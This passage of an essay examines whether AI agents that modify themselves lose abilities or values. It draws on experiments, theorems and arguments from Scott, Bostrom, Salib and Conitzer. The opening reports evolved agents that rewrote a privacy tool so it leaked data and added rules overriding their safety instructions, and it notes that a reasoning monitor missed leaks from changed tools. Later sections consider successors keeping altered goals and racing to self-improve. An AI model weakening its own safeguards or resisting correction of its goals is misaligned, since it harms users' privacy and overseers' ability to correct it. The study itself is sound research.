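The experiment used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. On the 720 final tests, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and the unchanging agents completed 35.7%, so the target skill did improve here. However, the evolved agents acted unsafely on 316 tests (43.9%), while the unchanging agents did so on none.

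The zero comes from the search, which looked for tests that the unchanging agent passed. The 43.9% should also be read with caution. Suppose self-change had no effect and each agent failed on a random quarter of its attempts. On any one version of a test, the evolved agent would fail and the unchanging agent would pass 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75). Over six versions, the search would find at least one such case 71% of the time. Real failures are less random than this, since some tests are harder than others, but the 43.9% still depends heavily on how well the judge, Kimi K2.5, which was also one of the models under test, rejected coincidences.

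A better comparison includes every version of every test that the search tried. The evolved agents failed on 1,105 of 3,435 versions (32%) and the unchanging agents on 833 (24%). On 514 versions only the evolved agent failed, and on 242 only the unchanging one did. This is good evidence that self-change made the agents less safe, though the effect is much smaller than in the headline figures. The search was still biased towards tests that the evolved agent would fail, and versions of the same test aren't independent. Running two unchanging agents through the same search would show how large a difference the method produces by itself.

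The updates make the causal claim more convincing. One agent rewrote a tool that had hidden private details by default so that it hid them only on request. Other agents added rules for "all future" tasks, and these overrode the safety instructions at the top of the same file. Das and colleagues don't yet know how much any one update contributed. They acknowledge that finding out would require comparing the evolved agent with a copy that lacks only that update.

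These losses are easy to undo by restoring the old files, but harder to notice. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads Kimi's written reasoning before Kimi acts. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those from changed tools, because a faulty tool can leak data while the reasoning looks harmless.

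### Updates that make an agent less capable

In one of SEABench's nine combinations of model and type of change, the target skill got worse. Kimi's changes to its tools lowered task completion by 12.5 points, because the new tools were less useful on tasks other than those that prompted them. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) describes the same problem with written procedures that agents develop through practice. With 10 of 36 such procedures, the agent did worse on new tasks than it did without one, and the procedures that transferred worst presented a fix for one training task as a rule for every task. Running the agent with an edit predicted the edit's effect much better than having a model read it. This counts against self-redesign in which an agent approves changes because they look sensible.

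An average can hide these losses too. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), forgetting in self-evolving agents is rare but severe, and a minority of runs account for most of the loss. Other failures are obvious, as in a case from *SEAGym* (2026) where an agent's update broke the format of its own messages and the agent solved only 1 of 20 current tasks. After a repair, it solved 10. When researchers replayed earlier tasks, the final version solved 38 that the broken version had failed, and failed only one that it had solved before the repair.

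### A theorem about self-modification and learning

The experiments show what particular agents lost. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask when *any* self-modifying agent can still learn reliably. They distinguish five kinds of self-change:

- Algorithmic changes alter how the agent learns from data, such as its learning rate.
- Representational changes alter the family of predictors it can choose from.
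- Architectural changes alter how information flows through it.
- Substrate changes alter the kind of machine it runs on.
- Metacognitive changes alter the rule by which it accepts or rejects other changes.

The theorem concerns a guarantee from learning theory. For any source of data, a number of examples that can be fixed in advance makes it very likely that the learner will pick a predictor nearly as good as the best in its family. This holds only if the family isn't too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the gap between the chosen predictor and the best one is at most

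√(K / m),

where K is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a VC dimension of 100, the gap is at most about 0.1. With a VC dimension of 10,000, the limit is 1, which says nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

A self-modifying agent can also change the family of predictors. Wang and colleagues combine all the families that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes, and prove that the guarantee holds if and only if this combined family has a finite VC dimension. The first version of the paper limited each family separately. A later version corrects this, because infinitely many families with one predictor each can together form a family that fits anything.

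An agent can break the condition through changes that each look like an improvement. Suppose it has 20 noisy examples, each a number with a yes-or-no label, and predicts the label from the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best fit to those examples and often improves it. At degree 19 it can fit all 20 labels, even if they are random. An agent that accepts every change that raises its score will keep raising the degree, and its predictions for new numbers will get worse. The paper's rule requires the agent to prove that a change raises its utility, but this doesn't help because the proof covers only the immediate score, not what the agent will be able to learn later.

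Some of the assumptions are harmless simplifications, such as changing one part of the agent at a time and ignoring computing time. Three others matter more. The first is that examples come independently from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions influence what it sees next. The second is that flexibility can grow without limit. A computer with N bits of memory can't reach a VC dimension above N, so on any real machine the guarantee never fails outright, though it may require impractically many examples. The third is that the agent's utility directly rewards flexibility. Few designers would choose such a utility, but the proof that an agent *will* destroy its own guarantee depends on it.

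The most important assumption is that the guarantee must hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks can already fit almost any labels, yet they predict well on the data people actually use, so a system that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn.

The theorem also gives the high-modernist analogy less support than the paper's title suggests. In the theorem the danger is too much flexibility, whereas in Scott's forestry example it was simplification. The theorem also covers only the loss of reliable learning, not the loss of existing skills or dispositions. Pruning usually makes a network's family of predictors smaller, which is safe by this standard even if the network can no longer process Lithuanian.

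Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change to itself only if the change passes two gates. It must clearly improve results on separate validation data, and it must keep the agent within a family of models whose flexibility has a fixed limit. In their simulations, agents with both gates made a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without them kept changing and got worse on new data. The protection fails if the agent can rewrite the gates, and it may have a reason to, since they block changes that would raise its score. Another gate added to protect these two would itself need protection, a problem Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved.

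*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to dispositions. Safety training is also learning from a limited number of examples, so if an agent becomes too flexible, a correction may change its behaviour only in the cases people showed it. The experiments above don't test this position paper's argument. There were losses in those experiments, but no sign that the agents had become harder to correct.

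An older theoretical result is more reassuring about an agent's goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent won't change its goals if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its present goals. For example, an agent that wants to protect private data would keep that goal because it would foresee that a different one would lead it to leak the data. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. The assistant that stopped hiding private details by default may not have wanted to expose anyone. It changed a tool to finish one task, and the change caused harm during a later task.

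## How far the evidence carries over to an agent that redesigns itself

The agents in those experiments changed small parts of themselves, such as a tool or a set of notes, under procedures that people had designed. The high-modernist analogy is about an advanced agent that plans its own next version. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a simple test of how close current systems are to doing this. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did this from one prompt and, when asked for a better model, tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was much weaker than the system that built it, so the trial shows that AI can carry out the steps, but not that it can design something better than itself.

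An agent that could do so would differ from both the planners and the engineers in the analogy:

| | State planner | Engineer compressing a network | Agent redesigning itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Revenue, control or an ideal order | Lower running costs at the same score | Whatever it values, often greater ability |
| Access to what it changes | Maps and surveys | Every weight, with few explanations | Every weight, perhaps with better explanations |
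| Who bears the loss | Mostly other people | Mostly users | The agent and anyone who depends on it |
| Way back | Slow or none | The old file | The old file, if someone still uses it |

Most of these differences favour the agent, but only under certain conditions.

### Plans that worked

The analogy starts from Scott's account of planned simplification, so it is weaker if such plans often succeed. Paul Seabright's 1999 review of Scott's book opens with a plan that succeeded. In the early 1970s a couple with no wine-making experience bought a vineyard in the Languedoc. Two professors told them that careful textbook methods could produce wine to match the best of Bordeaux. They followed the advice, and the wine became famous. Seabright reports that nobody who hears the beginning of the story expects it to end well, because people prefer stories in which theory fails.

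Scott chose his cases because they had failed, as his subtitle makes clear, so they can show how plans go wrong but not how often. Seabright also separates two meanings of "fail". A plan may deliver less than its keenest supporters hoped, as almost all do, or it may leave people worse off than if nobody had tried it. Soviet collectivisation failed in the stronger sense. Scientific agriculture has caused serious environmental problems, but the share of people in extreme poverty is probably lower than ever. Modern hygiene sharply reduced infant mortality, largely by replacing folk practices such as using rusty sickles to cut umbilical cords.

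Scott acknowledges some of these successes, but Seabright complains that Scott then goes back to treating all the failures as comparable, and never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The same question applies to a compressed network, because a model that has lost its ability to use Lithuanian but now runs on a cheap phone may still be worth having.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, gives another counterexample: English farmers learned from systematic experiments which crop rotations and nutrients gave the best lasting yields. They could try a rotation within a few years, while a single planting of spruce could take eighty. An agent that can test a change in an hour is closer in this respect to the farmers than to the spruce growers.

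DeLong also points out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made Scott's main argument decades earlier. Hayek argued that the knowledge that keeps an economy running is scattered among many people, who can't pass it all to a central planner and need the freedom and the incentive to use it themselves. This part of the argument transfers badly to a neural network, because an agent can copy all its weights exactly and the weights have no interests that a plan could frustrate. The comparison holds only in that nobody knows what most of the weights do.

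### Going back to an earlier copy

An agent that saves its weights before a change can restore them afterwards, so a loss of ability need not be permanent if the agent notices it. But current models can be poor judges of their own changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which models repeatedly revised themselves and decided which changes to keep. GPT-4o went through 101 rounds. At 20 of these, a judge compared the old and new versions without knowing which was newer, and couldn't tell them apart. It rated GPT-5.1's changes as worse more often than better. The models kept changes based on a single sample conversation, without considering that another sample might have turned out differently. More careful testing would correct that mistake, and both models are older than the best current ones.

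Small risks also add up. If each change had a 1% chance of causing a loss that the agent missed, 100 changes would bring the chance of at least one such loss to 63%. By the time the agent noticed, many later changes might depend on the faulty one, and going back to the version before it would mean giving up whatever the agent had gained since.

The new version may also not want to go back. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers AI systems whose improved versions end up with different goals, and argues in a shorter version of the paper that such a successor would want to keep its new goals. This makes a lost disposition harder to repair than a lost skill. An agent that can no longer read Lithuanian will notice when it needs to read some, and will want the skill back, but an agent that no longer cares about privacy has no reason of its own to restore that concern.

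Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests a remedy he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, a mind gives someone it trusts, such as a copy of itself, the authority to reverse the change within a set period. The copy would still have the old values when it decides. But the period may end before the loss appears, and the copy needs some way to enforce its decision on a more capable successor. A later change could also weaken the pact. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement procedure may accept changes that the old one would have rejected, so any guarantee about the old procedure needs checking again.

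### Testing for losses that nobody has named

An agent that could run thousands of copies of itself could test far more widely than an engineer can. It could give the old and new versions the same inputs and look for differences, as researchers did when they counted flips in quantized models, so it wouldn't need a list of its abilities. Scott's foresters lacked this advantage because they had no intact copy of the old forest to compare with the new one.

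The comparison can still miss rare cases. Suppose one in a million of the agent's inputs involves a certain kind of situation. The agent would need about 3 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one example. Testing that many may be practical for short questions, but not for situations that take months to develop. And a biased sample, like the English-only calibration text, may contain no examples, however large it is.

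The agent then has to decide which differences are losses, because a redesign should change some answers for the better. The new version may judge by standards that the redesign has altered, while the old version may not understand why a new answer is better. Conitzer raises a similar problem about human overseers. Experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, so people would find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing that its successor was safe. If the successor thought in concepts that people lacked, they might not understand what they were being asked to approve.

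Smaller steps would help, since the old version would then be nearly as capable as the new one. An agent could also track its alignment as well as its performance. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a method that monitors both in a self-improving system and penalises changes that break set constraints. But like the gates on self-evolving agents, this method protects only the properties it measures.

### Understanding what the parts do

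Scott's planners removed things whose use they didn't understand, so the comparison would largely fail for an agent that knew what each part of itself did. An agent could make a good start on learning this, since it could inspect every weight and try any change on a copy. But inspecting the weights wouldn't necessarily tell it what they do. In the earlier tests of self-evolving agents, reading an edit predicted its effect much less well than trying it did.

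The agent would also have to understand a successor that might be more complex than itself. Researchers have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate, but they haven't settled the question for language models. Bostrom argues that we should expect surprises even if a mind copies itself perfectly, because new abilities can combine with old ones in ways nobody can fully predict. He adds that the only sure way to prevent this might be to ban experiments and personal growth altogether, which he thinks would be undesirable.

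*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) is a theoretical analysis of how two limits affect an agent that can modify itself. Limited knowledge doesn't make the agent misaligned in future, but imperfect optimisation can make its alignment deteriorate exponentially with each change. If an error grew by a tenth with each change, it would be more than a hundred times as large after 50 changes. If the result holds for real systems, an agent couldn't keep its goals stable just by knowing more about its own workings. It would also have to choose well among the possible changes. The result concerns alignment, so it doesn't show whether an agent with limited knowledge would keep its skills.

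### Adding parts instead of removing them

Compression is meant only to save resources, but an agent that wanted more ability could add new parts and keep all its existing ones. Each transformer block adds its output to the numbers passing through it, so a new block that outputs only zeros leaves the model's answers unchanged. The agent could then train only that block and switch it off if anything went wrong. The pruning experiments give little reason to expect a loss from this kind of change.

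Adding something can still suppress what was there before, as when SE-Agent's notes on fixing bugs suppressed many of its refusals. Additions also take computing power to run. An agent that grew by 5% with each change would be more than eleven times its original size after 50 changes. Unless computing power was plentiful, it would eventually have a reason to cut something, and the pruning results would become relevant again.

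Building a successor from scratch, as in Conitzer's trial, differs from both. The successor has only the abilities its own training provides, and the procedure need not preserve the old ones. Experiments on damaged networks reveal little about this case. Testing whether each new generation of models keeps the rare abilities of the one before would provide better evidence.

### Rivals that keep only what pays

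Competition could make an agent cut functions even if it would prefer to keep them. Bostrom imagines a future in which people can run their minds on computers and trade separate mental abilities. A mind that hires specialist services for arithmetic, language and even decisions about its own life may do more work for less money than one that handles everything itself. Such minds gradually displace those that keep these functions as a hobby. Society might end up wealthy and highly organised but contain nobody conscious. In a second scenario, minds remain conscious but give up humour, love, art and play because endless dull work pays better.

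Scott's foresters eventually lost the timber they wanted, but Bostrom's minds may lose only things that don't help them compete, in which case their redesign succeeds by the measure that determines who survives. More testing wouldn't prevent these losses, because the minds could know exactly what they were giving up. Groups that expected to fall behind might even cut back on valued activities before any rival overtook them.

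Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. He notes that mental abilities may need to fit each other closely, in which case the most efficient combination might be roughly as broad as a human mind.

An agent might also compete without giving up its aims. One that wanted to protect wildlife could earn money and defend itself just as a ruthless rival would, then spend the money on wildlife. This becomes harder if its values forbid some profitable methods, such as lying, or require it to protect people who are slow and fragile. Careful checks on its own redesign would also slow it down. The hardest rival to compete with would be one that valued growth for its own sake, because it could put everything it gained into further growth. It would also have no reason to join an agreement to slow down, even though such an agreement can benefit all the agents involved when they merely fear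 each other.

Conitzer asks whether the choice to start recursive self-improvement is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The idea came up at a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, where some participants rejected it. A small model shows what the answer could depend on. Suppose two rivals each redesign themselves either quickly or carefully. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. If only one is quick, it wins. But a quick redesign has a probability p of ruining the agent's values, which would make the prize worthless by its original standards. The table gives an agent's expected payoff:

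| | Rival is careful | Rival is quick |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent is quick | 1 − p | 0.5 × (1 − p) |

If p is 0.2, an agent does better by hurrying whatever its rival does (0.8 against 0.5 if the rival is careful, 0.4 against 0 if the rival hurries). Both then hurry and get 0.4 each instead of the 0.5 they would get by both being careful, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If p is 0.6, an agent that hurries against a careful rival gets 0.4, less than the 0.5 from being careful, so two agents that trust each other to be careful have no reason to hurry. An agent that expects its rival to hurry should still hurry too. Strong evidence that quick redesign ruins values could therefore help rivals hold back, but only if both believe it.

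### Could competition preserve values?

A more hopeful argument comes from biology. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight, yet no species has displaced all the others. When one becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it. Human affection, curiosity and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, partly because groups that cooperate tend to defeat individuals who don't. If many AI systems with similar power dealt with each other repeatedly and remembered who had cheated, they might develop similar values without anyone having to preserve ours.

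Critics of this argument object that cooperation among equals does little for the weak. Humans have strong social instincts but have still treated other animals badly, and AI systems might trust only each other. Critics also distinguish caring about a friend from finding cooperation useful, because an agent that cooperates only when it is useful can stop when it isn't. A very capable agent might calculate when cheating was worthwhile instead of following a general rule of honesty. A system much stronger than all the others would also have less need to cooperate.

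Even stable cooperation among AI systems might preserve little of value if the systems experienced nothing. Bostrom observes that people usually value companies and states only for what they do for conscious beings, and on this view a world of such systems would be like a world of companies without people.

Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to such a world by default, only a single decision-making power over the whole world could prevent it. Such a power might tax minds that outsource their functions and subsidise those that keep them. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals. He acknowledges that a world power could also make oppression global and permanent. It would face Scott's problem too, since its officials would need explicit rules for deciding which kinds of mind to subsidise.

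### Two opposed conclusions

The analogy could support either the conclusion that self-redesign is dangerous because it destroys what is valued, or the opposite prediction that prudent agents will redesign themselves slowly and so keep their values.

An agent that redesigns itself would become more dangerous if it lost its restraint but kept or gained ability, and less dangerous if it damaged its ability to plan, write code and recall facts. Most of the compression experiments measured losses of skill, so they give little direct evidence that an agent could lose restraint while staying capable. The tests of self-evolving agents are more relevant, since some agents became less safe as they got better at their tasks. To argue from this evidence that self-redesign is dangerous, one must also explain why an agent wouldn't notice or reverse the loss before it had the power to do serious harm,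 and specify whose values are at stake. An agent that never cared about people could redesign itself without losing anything it valued and still endanger them.

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that if people find it hard to make a more intelligent system share their goals, an AI agent should expect the same difficulty with an improved version of itself. It would therefore avoid major improvements unless it could guarantee that its goals would survive. Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new system starts to dismantle its creator's hardware for the metal. Giving both systems the same goal doesn't necessarily help, because if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they compete for the same steel.

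In Salib's account, an agent's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version. An agent that can improve itself before it recognises the risk may go ahead. If it recognises the risk but can't yet solve alignment, it has reason to wait. Once it has solved alignment, it can proceed safely. Salib thinks agents will probably recognise the risk in time, because people already recognise it without having solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress would pause at roughly human level if the choice were left to the AI systems.

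Cautious agents may not get to decide whether they are improved. Conitzer reports that AI companies have started to pursue recursive self-improvement, so the decision may belong to people who want faster progress. Some improvements also carry little risk to an agent's goals, such as running the same program on faster processors, and a cautious agent could become much more powerful through these alone. Rivalry could also push agents to improve themselves despite the risks, as it pushes people to build more capable AI. Salib, citing research in game theory, answers that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people can. His argument holds only if this is true of nearly every system able to improve itself, since one that went ahead alone could put pressure on the rest to follow.

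The compression experiments give a prudent agent another reason for care, because a successor with the right goals might still lack an important ability. But suitable tests revealed many of the losses, so the agent has reason to test more rather than stop improving, and the extra testing may not take long. Even if agents did move slowly, they would be protecting the values they already had, including any that were harmful to people.
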